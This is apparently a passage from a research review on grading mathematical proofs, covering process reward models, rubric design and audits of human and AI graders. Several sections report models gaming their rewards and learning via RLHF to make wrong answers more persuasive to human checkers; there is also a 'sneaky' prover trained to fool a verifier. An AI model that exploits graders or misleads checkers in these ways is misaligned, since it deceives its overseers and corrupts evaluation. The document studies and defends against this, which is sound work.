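Summing the step scores rewards extra steps that score well, whereas taking the minimum rewards leaving out anything that might be wrong. Using only the last step's score gives the model less reason to stop early, at least when the PRM estimates the chance of success, because introducing a hard problem doesn't make success more likely. But the PRMs in the table also differ from each other, so the rule for combining step scores may not explain all of the contrast.

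Cheng and colleagues found another exploit, which came from a different part of the training method. One way of comparing solutions penalised those with more steps, so the model put its whole solution into a single enormous step, leaving the PRM only one step to score.

Their best remedy was to also reward correct final answers on a tenth of the problems. The model no longer learned to give empty replies, and its average rose to 53.3%. Nearly all of that last gain came from one small set of problems, AMC23, whose score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The average on the other four sets rose only from 45.4% to 46.0%. The known answers clearly made training more stable, but there is only weak evidence that they made this model better at mathematics.

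Checking final answers does not remove every exploit. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's scores, and the model started to produce very long, repetitive solutions that ended in the right answer. The answer checker passed these solutions, and the PRM, whose training data contained nothing like them, did not penalise them. Training collapsed within five updates.

A PRM with fewer false positives should be harder to exploit. Agrawal and colleagues tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with either the original PRM or the PRISM version as the reward. The model scored 42.5% on GSM8K when trained with the PRISM version and 31.2% when trained with the original. The PRISM version also led to a higher score on AMC problems (9.6% against 3.6%) but a slightly lower one on OlympiadBench (4.0% against 5.0%). The comparison leaves out the model's scores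 before training, so it shows which PRM was the better reward but not whether either one improved the model.

AI judges can learn to exploit scores too. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* describes training a judge to write critiques similar to human ones. When the reward depended on how many of the human criticisms the judge covered, the judge wrote far too many criticisms. A measure that also penalised irrelevant criticisms worked for longer, but the judge eventually began to repeat itself. The reward for its critiques rose while the reward for its verdicts fell.

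### Training that misled people

A model can exploit human approval in the same way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict people's judgments, and a language model is then trained to get high predicted scores. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers more convincing.

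The study used two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. People then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, the model wrote a program, and students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. The table shows how often people accepted wrong outputs, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

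| Task and reward | False positives before training | False positives after training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so people had not become careless. On the story questions, the trained model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. Its wrong programs often passed every test a student wrote.

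Those programs were also harder to read, with more complicated structure and fewer separate functions. Students who could not follow the logic relied on their tests, which the programs passed. Training for approval therefore favours errors the grader will miss, and clumsy writing can hide them as well as polished writing can.

A later paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on how far the study applies to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found that the reward models were never given the story, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded right. The language model received a shortened version that lacked enough information to determine the answer in about 86–88% of cases. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

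Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for one of the three settings, the story questions with the general reward model. They supplied the full stories, switched to a newer language model that could fit them in its input, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell. When they went back to the shortened stories but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but that pattern did not return.

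They did not repeat the tests on people, so the measurements by Wen and colleagues still show that those particular models became more misleading. But the measurements are poor evidence that RLHF normally has this effect, because the models had little chance of learning to be right and persuasion was the main thing left to reward. A model trained against a PRM that cannot check the mathematics is in a similar position.

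### Prover–verifier games

In the second 2024 study with human checkers, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train a model whose errors are easy to spot. They first trained a model only to get the right answers to school-level word problems. Its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people with 45 seconds to check each one made more mistakes.

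They then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller grader, the verifier. The prover earns reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on a mixture that includes the latest solutions of both kinds. The new verifier learns from the errors that fooled the previous one, so the prover has to find different errors.

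The sneaky prover needed more training steps to fool the verifier as the rounds went on. After the first round, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power resisted every attack within the 8,000 steps allowed, while those with a thousandth remained vulnerable for several more rounds. Verifiers as large as the prover did not become more robust in this game, perhaps because the prover could predict their mistakes too easily.

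People also benefited, although only the verifier had taken part in the training. In later rounds they judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately, and by the end they did as well as they had on the original model's solutions, even though the prover now solved more problems. The flaws in the sneaky solutions, however, became fewer and subtler, and people caught these solutions less often. Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

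They also tried rewarding the prover only for the verifier's score, without checking the answer. In each round, they trained the prover until its accuracy fell below 20%. This usually took longer in later rounds, so the verifier was becoming harder to exploit. People did not become significantly better at judging the solutions, but that finding also comes from a flawed pilot.

The game has a limitation for grading steps, because it counts a solution as right if the final answer is right. The helpful prover would succeed by cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, and the verifier could learn to accept that step.

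The prover also reached about 60% accuracy when trained with the game, compared with 80% when trained for correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax" and suggest that a second model could rewrite finished solutions to make them easier to check. Kim and Lee (2026) built such a model in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They train the solver only for correct answers, and a separate translator rewrites its solutions for the verifier without changing the answer.

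In Kim and Lee's test on school-level problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time, the translated solutions 56.9%, and a prover trained in the ordinary game 22.3%. Kim and Lee note that part of this gap may exist because their ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its solution. The translations became shorter and more structured over the rounds. But a faithful translator has to present the solver's wrong answers too, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people find the errors more easily in the translated version.

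## Which rubric designs resist fluent errors?

A rubric resists fluent errors best when it ties each mark to a specific result and tells the grader what the solution must show to earn it. Such rubrics clearly improve how AI judges give partial credit, but there is less evidence that they help judges reject a wrong proof that looks complete. Stricter wording tends to replace false positives with false negatives.

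### One judgment or several

A holistic rubric describes several levels of quality, and the marker picks the one that fits the whole solution. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a three-level holistic rubric to train an AI grader. A proof scores 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if the logic is sound but has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal error or a severe gap. An analytic rubric divides the mark among parts of the solution, and the marker adds up the scores for each part.

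Holistic rubrics suit unusual proofs because they don't assume a particular method, but their wording can let fluency affect the score. The top level of the template for QEDBench's expert rubrics requires a proof that the reader can follow easily. The next two levels depend on whether the one remaining flaw is an "oversight", which scores 0.9 and passes, or an "error", which scores 0.75 and fails. If a proof says that squaring is an equivalence on x ≥ −6, a marker might wonder whether the student knew the right condition but wrote down the wrong one, and polished wording makes that kinder reading more tempting.

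Analytic rubrics have markers answer narrower questions, which leaves less room for such guesses. But the sound parts of a failed argument can still add up to a respectable total, as when a circular argument earned three points out of seven under the rubric for induction proofs. The separate scores also may not be independent, because a marker who likes the start of a solution may be generous with every later part, which is called the halo effect.

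### What olympiad schemes refuse to reward

Olympiad marking schemes are analytic rubrics that also list what earns nothing. The scheme that Ma and colleagues used for the polynomial problem gives no marks for working through specific examples or for noting that the polynomial's roots are not zero. That remark is true and would fit into a good proof, but it follows immediately from the problem statement. A solution that stops after the second of the four stages earns at most 3 points out of 7, however well it introduces the remaining stages.

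*RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle to a scale from 1 to 4. Human markers gave the lowest grade both to solutions with nothing right in them and to solutions that only restated straightforward facts from the problem.

University rubrics can be more generous. One QEDBench problem asks for a path through a network of n points, in which every set of n/2 points has at least n/2 + αn neighbours. A solution that merely asserts "by expansion there is a path" still scores 0.25. But the same rubric names the calculation on which the proof depends. A set of at least n/2 + αn points and a set of at least (1 − α)n points must share at least

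(n/2 + αn) + (1 − α)n − n = n/2

points, and the rubric tells the grader to verify that the student reaches this result. A student cannot satisfy that item with vocabulary alone.

### Preventing halo effects among human markers

In a 2013 experiment, Malouff, Emmerton and Schutte had university teachers grade a student's talk and then an unrelated piece of the same student's written work. Teachers who saw a good talk gave the written work higher marks than those who saw a poor one. Malouff and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014 with 159 lecturers and teaching assistants, some of whom saw no talk. This third group's marks fell between those of the other two, so hiding the earlier performance removed its influence.

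A 2016 meta-analysis by Malouff and Thorsteinsson gives an idea of the size of such effects. It combined 20 experiments on irrelevant information about students, including their race, attractiveness and earlier work, and found an average bias of 0.36 standard deviations. The bias may be smaller for proofs, which leave less room for opinion.

Hiding authorship from graders is easy. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes two contests in 2025 whose official graders marked AI solutions. The organisers of the Miklós Schweitzer contest in Hungary did not tell the graders that some solutions came from an AI. The graders of the Putnam, an American university contest, knew that an AI had written the solutions but not which AI.

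An AI judge might favour proofs in its own style even when the author's name is hidden. When Ma and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge, it overrated Gemini's proofs by 1.42 points out of 7 and DeepSeek-R1's by 0.45, and slightly underrated o3's. However, when o3 was the judge, it also overrated Gemini's proofs more than any others. Gemini's errors may have been harder to find, as they were for the graders on Hard2Verify.

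Another precaution is to mark every student's answer to one question before starting the next. This stops a marker from carrying an impression from one of a student's answers to the next. MathArena went further for a 2025 university contest by having two people each mark five problems and review the other's decisions on the remaining five.

Neither arrangement prevents a halo effect within a single solution, because the marker reads the student's correct squaring and factorising immediately before the false claim of equivalence. A rubric can help only if it makes the marker test that claim.

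Double marking reduces individual lapses but leaves the most convincing errors. Suppose half the wrong steps in a set of solutions are obvious and half are plausible, and a marker misses 10% of the obvious ones and 50% of the plausible ones. One marker passes 30% of the wrong steps. If a second marker works independently and either can reject a step, 13% get through, but 96% of those are plausible errors. The second marker also adds some false alarms.

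### Comparing solutions instead of scoring them

Comparative judgement does away with the rubric. Judges see two solutions at a time and choose the better one, and a statistical model turns many such choices into a scale. In the usual model, the chance that a solution of quality a beats one of quality b is

1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

The method removes differences in severity between markers, because nobody has to decide what deserves 5 out of 7. Jones and Inglis (2015) tried it on a problem-solving examination taken by 750 secondary pupils. Experts in mathematics education judged the scripts, and the resulting scale scored well on the researchers' measures of reliability and validity. The examiners also wrote more open questions when they did not have to produce a marking scheme.

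Fluency could still affect every comparison. Suppose a correct but plain solution is one unit better than a polished wrong one, so judges who ignore polish prefer it 73% of the time. If polish adds half a unit to the wrong solution's perceived quality, the figure drops to 62%. Collecting more judgments would make the estimate of the wrong solution's quality more precise, but the estimate would still be inflated. Reliability measures agreement among judges, so it cannot reveal a preference they share. An experimenter could detect that preference by putting matched pairs among the scripts.

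Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, then tested several methods of picking the best one, including comparisons by an AI judge. Scoring each proof separately with a marking scheme worked better than either a knockout tournament or comparing every proof with every other. The scoring method also used a reference solution and the median of five runs, so its advantage may come more from the extra information than from separate scoring.

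### Giving an AI judge a scheme and a reference solution

The same study provides the clearest evidence on AI judges. It tested each judge with and without a marking scheme and a reference solution. The table shows how far the judges' scores were above or below the experts' on average, on a scale from 0 to 7.

| Judge | Neither | Reference only | Scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
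| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

Every judge was too generous when it had neither the scheme nor the reference solution, and the scheme corrected this much more than the reference did. All five judges gave higher scores when they had both than when they had the scheme alone. A judge that has just read a complete proof may credit a solution with steps that only the reference contains, although the study did not test this.

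Without the scheme and reference, the o3 judge overrated proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points. It also gave good proofs about 0.8 points less than it did with the scheme and reference. Ma and colleagues suggest that a judge without this help cannot determine how far a solution has progressed.

A judge with zero average bias can still make mistakes. With both aids, o3's scores still differed from the experts' by 0.96 points on average, compared with 1.68 without them. When Ma and colleagues inspected the failures of their best grader, which used o3, over-crediting and under-crediting were about equally common. The grader rewarded solutions that followed the structure of the rubric or introduced sophisticated machinery, even when their central claims were false. It also treated some fatal errors as minor gaps in justification. A marking scheme can therefore introduce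 a new source of over-crediting, because a plausible but wrong solution may receive marks for resembling the route the scheme describes.

Part of the improvement may also come from the judges and the experts using the same scheme for each problem. When Ma and colleagues had the same model write new schemes from the same prompt, o3 agreed less well with the experts. The new schemes may have been worse, or the original ones may have shown o3 how many points the experts would give for each lemma, which improves agreement without making the judge any better at finding errors.

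### Which part of the rubric helps?

Mahdavi and colleagues separated the reference solution from the rubric more fully. Their grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, first sorts known solutions into groups and finds the group closest to the submitted proof. It then breaks the reference solution into main ideas, divides 7 points among them, and marks the proof against this rubric. One version gives more points to ideas that are harder to think of. Another gives points for milestones, which are intermediate statements that the submitted proof has established by any route.

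The table shows the average error in points on two sets of olympiad solutions. The first comes from MathArena, and the second contains Gemini's own solutions to problems proposed for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

| Method | MathArena | IMO proposals |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, no reference or rubric | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Reference, no rubric | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Reference and rubric | 1.49 | 1.26 |
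| Rubric weighted by difficulty of ideas | 1.33 | 1.19 |
| Rubric based on milestones | 1.26 | 1.20 |

The one-pass grader did worse on both sets than giving every solution the average mark, which would have produced errors of 1.87 and 1.68. On the MathArena solutions, the reference hardly helped until the grader turned it into a rubric. Averaging repeated one-pass scores brought no consistent improvement, so extra computation does not explain the gain.

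The rubrics mostly improved partial credit. The one-pass grader almost never gave less than 3 points, even to solutions that deserved less, and the rubrics corrected this. But all the methods, including the one-pass grader, separated nearly complete MathArena proofs from the rest quite well. So the results are good evidence that a rubric reduces credit for unfinished work, but weaker evidence that it helps a grader find one false step in an otherwise convincing proof.

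Ospanov and colleagues tested this harder case with their planted errors. The scheme and reference solution improved agreement with experts on average, but GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B agreed better without them. These smaller models often failed to follow the reference and made things up. Even with both aids, some larger models were very lenient. Kimi-K2.5 overrated the flawed proofs by 2.24 points, Qwen3.5-27B by 1.73 and Gemini 3 Pro by 1.35, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash underrated them by 0.69. The same scheme can bring one judge's bias close to zero and leave another far too lenient.

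Taking the commonest of 16 scores barely reduced the leniency. A different procedure, MABGrader, worked better. The model argues for each possible grade from 0 to 7, then rates how fair each argument is. It chooses which grade g to examine next by the largest value of

average rating of g + c√(2 ln t / N)

where t is the number of the round, N is how often it has already examined that grade, and c controls how much it explores. The second term keeps it from settling too soon on a grade that merely looked good at first. After 16 rounds, Kimi's bias had fallen to 0.20 and Gemini's to 0.34, but Qwen had become too harsh, at −0.98. All these figures come from only 48 proofs of six problems.

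Arguing for a low grade forces the model to look for faults, which may explain the improvement. But the same model writes the arguments and rates them, so an error it cannot recognise may survive both stages.

### How strictly should a judge follow the scheme?

A scheme should help the judge recognise a valid proof without forcing every proof to follow the same route. The prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) calls the scheme "advisory guidance, not a script". A strict prompt that *QED-Nano* tested is less clear, because it requires the judge to follow the scheme but ranks it third, after the validity of the reasoning and the conditions of the problem.

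This order matters for fluent errors. If the scheme came first, a solution could earn points for reaching each checkpoint even if the reasoning between checkpoints was invalid. Putting validity first gives the judge a reason to withhold those points if it detects the error.

Ma and colleagues compared flexible instructions with strict ones that penalised any deviation from the scheme. Strict instructions roughly halved the leniency of Gemini and o4-mini, to 0.32 and 0.40 points, but made o3 too harsh. All three judges also ranked proofs of the same problem less consistently with the experts' order.

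In QEDBench, another test of strict wording, Gonzalez and colleagues had AI judges grade the same proofs under two rubrics. The expert rubric allows standard graduate-level theorems and lets a writer skip steps that are trivial to a specialist. The course-specific rubric follows undergraduate definitions and penalises advanced theorems used without derivation. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores correlated slightly less with the experts' under the course-specific rubric (0.67) than under the expert rubric (0.69), and the average difference between its scores and theirs rose from 0.13 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

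Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that more detailed instructions do little to improve a judge. Their comparison cannot establish this, because the human experts graded only with the expert rubric. A judge that followed the course-specific rubric perfectly would have marked down proofs that the experts gave full credit, so its agreement with them would have fallen. The course-specific rubric is also stricter mainly about which theorems a proof may use, and it contains no instruction to look harder for false steps.

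The error rates shifted slightly. GPT-5.2 Pro's false-positive rate fell from 38.0% to 34.4%, while its false-negative rate rose from about 9% to 11%. In 1,000 proofs, it would pass about 12 fewer bad ones and reject about 16 more good ones. For DeepSeek-V3, the false-positive rate fell by 4.5 percentage points and the false-negative rate rose by 3.8. Some of the additional false negatives may be correct applications of a rule the experts never used.

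Asking for the score first may also have limited how much any rubric could help. Each judge had to return only a score, and was asked to justify it afterwards. A reasoning model might have worked through the rubric privately before answering, but other models had no chance to do so. A rubric that names a calculation to verify is more likely to help if the judge has to write out the check before scoring.

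### Checking whether the claimed flaws are real

Shao and colleagues add a second check to their grader. The reward for training the grader at first depended mainly on how close its score was to the expert's. If an expert gave a proof 0.5, the grader could earn full reward by giving 0.5 and inventing a flaw to justify it. To prevent this, a second model, the meta-verifier, examines whether the claimed flaws exist and whether they justify the score. The new reward is a product,

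R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

so a correct score supported by an invented flaw earns little or nothing.

The meta-verifier's rating of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grader's scores remained as accurate as before. Human ratings might show a smaller gain, because the grader was trained to score well with the meta-verifier. The unchanged accuracy suggests that training with the meta-verifier made the grader's explanations more honest without making it better at telling good proofs from bad.

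The check mainly keeps correct steps from being wrongly marked as errors. In the first version, nothing prompts the meta-verifier to search a proof for errors that the grader missed. If the grader passes the claim about squaring and reports no flaw, the meta-verifier has no reported flaw to examine.

The second check is more useful against false positives when each proof has many analyses. To label new proofs for training, Shao and colleagues collect several analyses of each proof and look at those that give the lowest score. The proof gets that score if a majority of second checks confirm the flaws described in enough of those analyses. A single analysis can then be very strict without causing many false rejections, because other checks filter out its mistakes. If no analysis finds a genuine flaw, the proof scores 1, so a proof with an error that every analysis misses still enters the training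 data as correct. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgment but give no error rate.

### MathArena's pipeline

For the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, MathArena combined many of these safeguards. Gemini 3.1 Pro first drafted a scheme for each problem from several reference solutions. The researchers had to revise most of the drafts heavily, because some gave no credit for small variations on valid methods. They still underestimated how much the wording mattered, as small faults in phrasing often misled the AI judges and were a major source of disagreement with the human graders.

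Gemini then rewrote every proof in a uniform formal style without changing the mathematics. This should prevent a judge from favouring one model's presentation, and it could remove some of the writing habits that a model learns when training rewards them. But it would make the plain version of the student's claim about squaring read much like the polished one, and if polish hides errors, it would hide them equally in every model's proofs. The rewriting model could also repair a false step without mentioning it, so the researchers checked by hand that it had followed its instructions.

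Three models from different companies then graded each proof, with access to a program for checking calculations. If their scores were close, the lowest one counted, because the researchers had found that AI judges tend to give scores that are too high. Otherwise, each judge read all three evaluations and graded again, and the lowest of the new scores counted. This second round can alert the other judges to a real flaw that only one of them found, but it can also lead that judge to withdraw its objection.

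Taking the lowest score among several judges catches more flawed proofs but also rejects more sound ones. If each of three independent judges passes 40% of flawed proofs and rejects 10% of sound ones, requiring all three to pass a proof lets through only 6% of the flawed ones but rejects 27% of the sound ones. Real judges share many of their mistakes, so both effects would be smaller.

Finally, people reviewed every solution, using the judges' explanations to save time. For the two geometry problems, which produced pages of algebra, they assumed that the three judges had together found every relevant fault. A false step that all three missed there would also have passed human review. *Beyond Benchmarks* shows how to combine the rewriting, the three judges and the lowest-score rule, but it gives no separate results for them, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

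### Two rubrics for √(x+6) = x

The difference between a weak and a strong rubric is easiest to see on the student's polished solution, which wrongly keeps −2. A weak rubric might award five marks like this:

| Weak rubric | Available | Polished error |
|---|---|---|
| Considers where the square root is defined | 1 | 1 |
| Squares both sides correctly | 1 | 1 |
| Solves the quadratic | 1 | 1 |
| Explains how squaring affects the solutions | 1 | 1 |
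| Gives the correct final answer | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **5** | **4** |

The first item rewards the true but unhelpful condition x ≥ −6. The fourth asks for an explanation without saying that it must be right. A careful marker would withhold that mark, but the rubric gives a hurried one no reason to. A stronger version ties the marks to the points where a wrong solution must fail:

| Strong rubric | Available | Polished error |
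|---|---|---|
| Squares both sides and finds the roots 3 and −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Excludes −2 by showing that it gives 2 = −2, or by showing that x cannot be negative | 2 | 0 |
| Confirms 3 by substitution, or by showing that squaring is reversible when x ≥ 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Concludes that 3 is the only solution | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **5** | **1** |

The strong rubric also needs three rules. Stating that x ≥ −6 or using the word "equivalence" earns no marks. The grader must quote the line that excludes −2 and check it before giving the two marks. Any other valid argument earns full credit.

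The plain version of the error also gets 1 mark, since no item depends on its wording. A student who first notes that x must be at least 0, and then correctly calls squaring an equivalence for those values, gets all 5. One who writes only "−2 is extraneous, so x = 3" gets 2, which some teachers would call harsh. The rubric sets in advance how much an unexplained true step is worth, so the marker doesn't have to guess what the student understood.

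This rubric works well because its author knew the mistake beforehand. Nobody can list every false step that a new solution might contain, so a strong rubric also needs a general rule that graders award no marks that depend on a false claim. Graders can apply that rule only if they recognise that the claim is false.

### Matching the design to the fault

Nearly all the AI results in this section concern judges that can read a rubric. A rubric can affect a classifier PRM only through its training labels or the rule for combining its scores, but a generative model can take a rubric as input. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) trained a generative model to score solutions against problem-specific criteria, and found it more accurate than a PRM at detecting flawed reasoning. The table therefore shows which PRM failure each feature could address if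 researchers built it into the grader or its training.

| Rubric feature | Human bias it addresses | PRM failure it addresses | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks for named results, none for restating the problem | Credit for effort or vocabulary | High scores for empty steps and plans | Good for partial credit from AI judges (Ma and colleagues, Mahdavi and colleagues); weaker for exposing a single false step |
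| Reference solution | Trust in an argument the marker has not worked out | Inability to follow the mathematics | Mixed; it helped less than a scheme, and two small judges did better without either (Ospanov and colleagues) |
| Limit on the total after a serious error | Halo from the sound parts | A bad step diluted by a sum or mean | No separate test |
| Validity ranked above the scheme | Reward for following the expected route | High scores for familiar-looking steps | No separate test |
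| Stricter wording | General leniency | Too low a pass mark | Fewer false positives but more false negatives (Gonzalez and colleagues) |
| Hidden authorship and earlier work | Status and halo effects | None, since a PRM sees no name | Good for people, from randomised experiments outside mathematics |
| Marking question by question | Halo between answers | None, since a PRM scores solutions separately | Plausible, but untested here |
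| Uniform rewriting | Handwriting and presentation | Reward for learned writing habits | No separate test (*Beyond Benchmarks*) |
| Several markers, lowest score counts | One marker's lapse | Errors that other graders would catch | Follows from arithmetic if mistakes are independent, which they often are not |
| Second check on claimed flaws | Unfair deductions | False negatives | Moderate for honest explanations; no gain in score accuracy (Shao and colleagues) |
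| Comparative judgement | Differences in severity | Poorly calibrated scores | Good for reliability in people; untested against fluent errors |

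## How can a grader be tested for this fault?

An auditor can measure over-crediting by giving a grader steps of known correctness, each in a plain and a polished version. The auditor then counts how many wrong steps the grader passes, and how many of those it passes only in the polished version. The method works for both human and AI graders. But the results cover only the kinds of error in the test, and the auditor can't use them to predict what a model will learn to write when researchers train it against the grader.

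### Crossing logic with style

For the student's claim about √(x+6) = x, the audit needs four versions of the step:

| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Right | A square root is never negative, so x must be at least 0. Squaring doesn't change the answers there, so only 3 works. | On the domain x ≥ 0, which contains every solution because the radical is non-negative, squaring both sides is an equivalence. The solution set is therefore {3}. |
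| Wrong | The root makes sense when x is at least −6. Squaring doesn't change the answers there, so 3 and −2 both work. | On the domain x ≥ −6, where the radical is defined, squaring both sides is an equivalence. The two equations therefore have the same solution set, {−2, 3}. |

Each version goes into an otherwise identical solution, and an AI grader marks the four solutions separately. A human marker should see only one of them, because anyone who has found the error once will look for it again.

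Suppose 400 steps, each in four versions, produce these invented pass rates:

| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 91% |
| Wrong | 40% | 50% |

Polishing raises the false-positive rate from 40% to 50% but hardly changes the pass rate for right steps, so it mainly hides errors. If both rates had risen by the same amount, that would suggest a general bias toward polish. The gap between the two rates also shrinks from 50 points to 41, so the grader is worse at telling right steps from wrong ones when both are polished. The test should include some right steps that are hard to judge, so that polish has room to raise their pass rate.

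*RM-Bench* (2024) uses a larger version of this design for reward models that choose between two answers. Each answer comes in three styles (short, detailed, and detailed with formatting), which gives nine pairings of a right answer with a wrong one. In the hard pairings, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) points out that a model that judges only content should do well on all nine. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) kept the right answer short and made the wrong one longer or gave it formatting. The grader's accuracy generally fell, most sharply on chat and safety questions. However, a detailed answer contains more information than a short one, so these tests vary content along with style, whereas an audit of steps should keep the content fixed.

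### Planting realistic errors

The safest test starts with a solution that experts have found entirely correct. The auditor changes one step, such as replacing the condition x ≥ 0 with x ≥ −6, and then updates all the later steps to follow from the change. Otherwise, the grader could detect a mismatch between two lines without assessing the reasoning in either.

In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested AI judges used in a metric that counts a solution only if its answer is right and a judge approves its reasoning. They took 720 solutions with right answers and automatically edited each one to make four altered copies. The table shows how often three judges accepted each version. R1-distill is the small model that the metric's designers used as their judge. The figures for the shortened solutions are calculated from the reported drops in acceptance.

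| Version | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed mid-solution | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning removed | about 85% | about 92% | about 87% |
| Wrong final answer only | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Same wrong answer throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

The two larger judges usually rejected a wrong answer when it contradicted the reasoning, but accepted wrong answers more often when the reasoning agreed with them. An audit that changed only the final line would have made the judges look much better at finding errors than they are.

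The changed-number test may be weaker than it seems. Taşaltı and colleagues chose the number at random and did not check by hand whether later steps used it. Automatic edits like these can change a number that the argument doesn't depend on, and a sensible marker might treat such a change as a typing slip.

Having a language model write the errors can produce more natural ones. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, took 450 solutions from PRM800K in which people had marked every step correct, and had a model rewrite one step so that it no longer followed. They planted the error between 30% and 90% of the way through, so that judges could not find it by checking only the first and last steps. When asked whether that particular step followed from the earlier ones, GPT-4.1 passed 17.3% of the wrong steps, o4-mini 8.0% and DeepSeek-V3.1 5.3%. But DeepSeek-V3.1 also rejected 29.6% of the original,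 correct steps, against about 11% for the other two. (Mittal and Arike call these rejections false positives, the reverse of the usage here.)

The task was harder when the judges had to find the error in a whole solution. They reported an error in 88–94% of the flawed solutions but located it correctly in only 56–68%. They also reported errors in 40–55% of the unaltered solutions. An audit should therefore use the grader's normal prompt and input, include unaltered solutions, and ask the grader to locate any error it reports.

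Human markers need the same checks. In the experiment for *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), researchers planted exactly one error in each flawed solution and verified it by hand. Participants had to locate the error and then choose its type, so the researchers could tell whether someone had found the error or rejected the solution by luck.

Errors written by a model can be recognizable from their wording. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that a model asked to insert mistakes often admitted to making one, or made one that looked unnatural. Shihab and colleagues reviewed 200 of their corrupted solutions by hand and found that 98% kept the tone and formatting of the original. Another check is to train a simple classifier on style measures alone, as *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) does with its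 own pairs of answers. If the classifier can separate right versions from wrong ones without access to the mathematics, a grader could do the same.

### Changing only the style

The rewriting instructions in *Beyond Benchmarks* are a good model for style edits. They require every claim to keep its original rigour, forbid new reasoning, and tell the rewriting model never to judge or repair the proof. If the writer changes course halfway through, the rewrite must too.

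Instructions alone are not enough, because a model may still correct a false step. Shihab and colleagues had three experts check 500 altered solutions without knowing which alteration each had received or how the PRMs had scored it. The experts judged 1.1% of the solutions with added confident phrases invalid, 3.6% of those with added restatements, and 11.3% of those with reordered steps. Reordering is riskier because a step may end up before something it depends on.

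People should check a random sample of the pairs, not just those with large score changes, as happened with PRM-BiasBench. An edit that accidentally repairs an error may leave the score unchanged if the grader had missed the error. For a wrong step, the checker needs to confirm that both versions are wrong for the same reason.

### Why natural errors belong in the audit

Planted errors show whether style changes a grader's verdict. Measuring how often the grader fails on the work it will actually receive requires natural errors, which should come from current models because graders miss more errors in the work of stronger solvers.

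Ma and colleagues found natural examples by having o3 grade proofs with and without a reference solution and marking scheme. They inspected the 20 proofs whose two scores differed most, and 80% combined sophisticated presentation with a fundamental error. One proof scored 7 out of 7 without the solution and scheme but 1 with them, because o3 then detected that a key inequality could fail. These proofs are good test items, but they aren't evidence that polish caused the high scores, since most machine-written proofs look polished.

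*The Open Proof Corpus* is another source of natural errors that people have already labelled. After several hundred proofs, its markers began receiving summaries from o4-mini that pointed out possible gaps. The summaries didn't significantly change how often the markers agreed, but an auditor testing o4-mini should prefer labels from before the change, in case the markers and the model missed the same errors.

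A grader for schoolwork also needs to be tested on real students' errors. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 224 student answers from high-school examinations with 224 AI-written answers to the same problems. Gemini 3 Pro's score differed from the expert's by at least two points on 28.7% of the student answers and 12.8% of the AI-written ones. In a sample of 50 student answers, two human markers never differed by that much. The models that wrote the AI answers had been prompted to write like students, and changing the surface style did not close the gap, so the students' reasoning itself was probably harder for the grader to follow.

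### A worked audit

Take the 400 wrong steps from the invented audit. Polishing turns 60 fails into passes and 20 passes into fails:

| | Polished version passes | Polished version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain version passes** | 140 | 20 | 160 |
| **Plain version fails** | 60 | 180 | 240 |
| **Total** | 200 | 200 | 400 |

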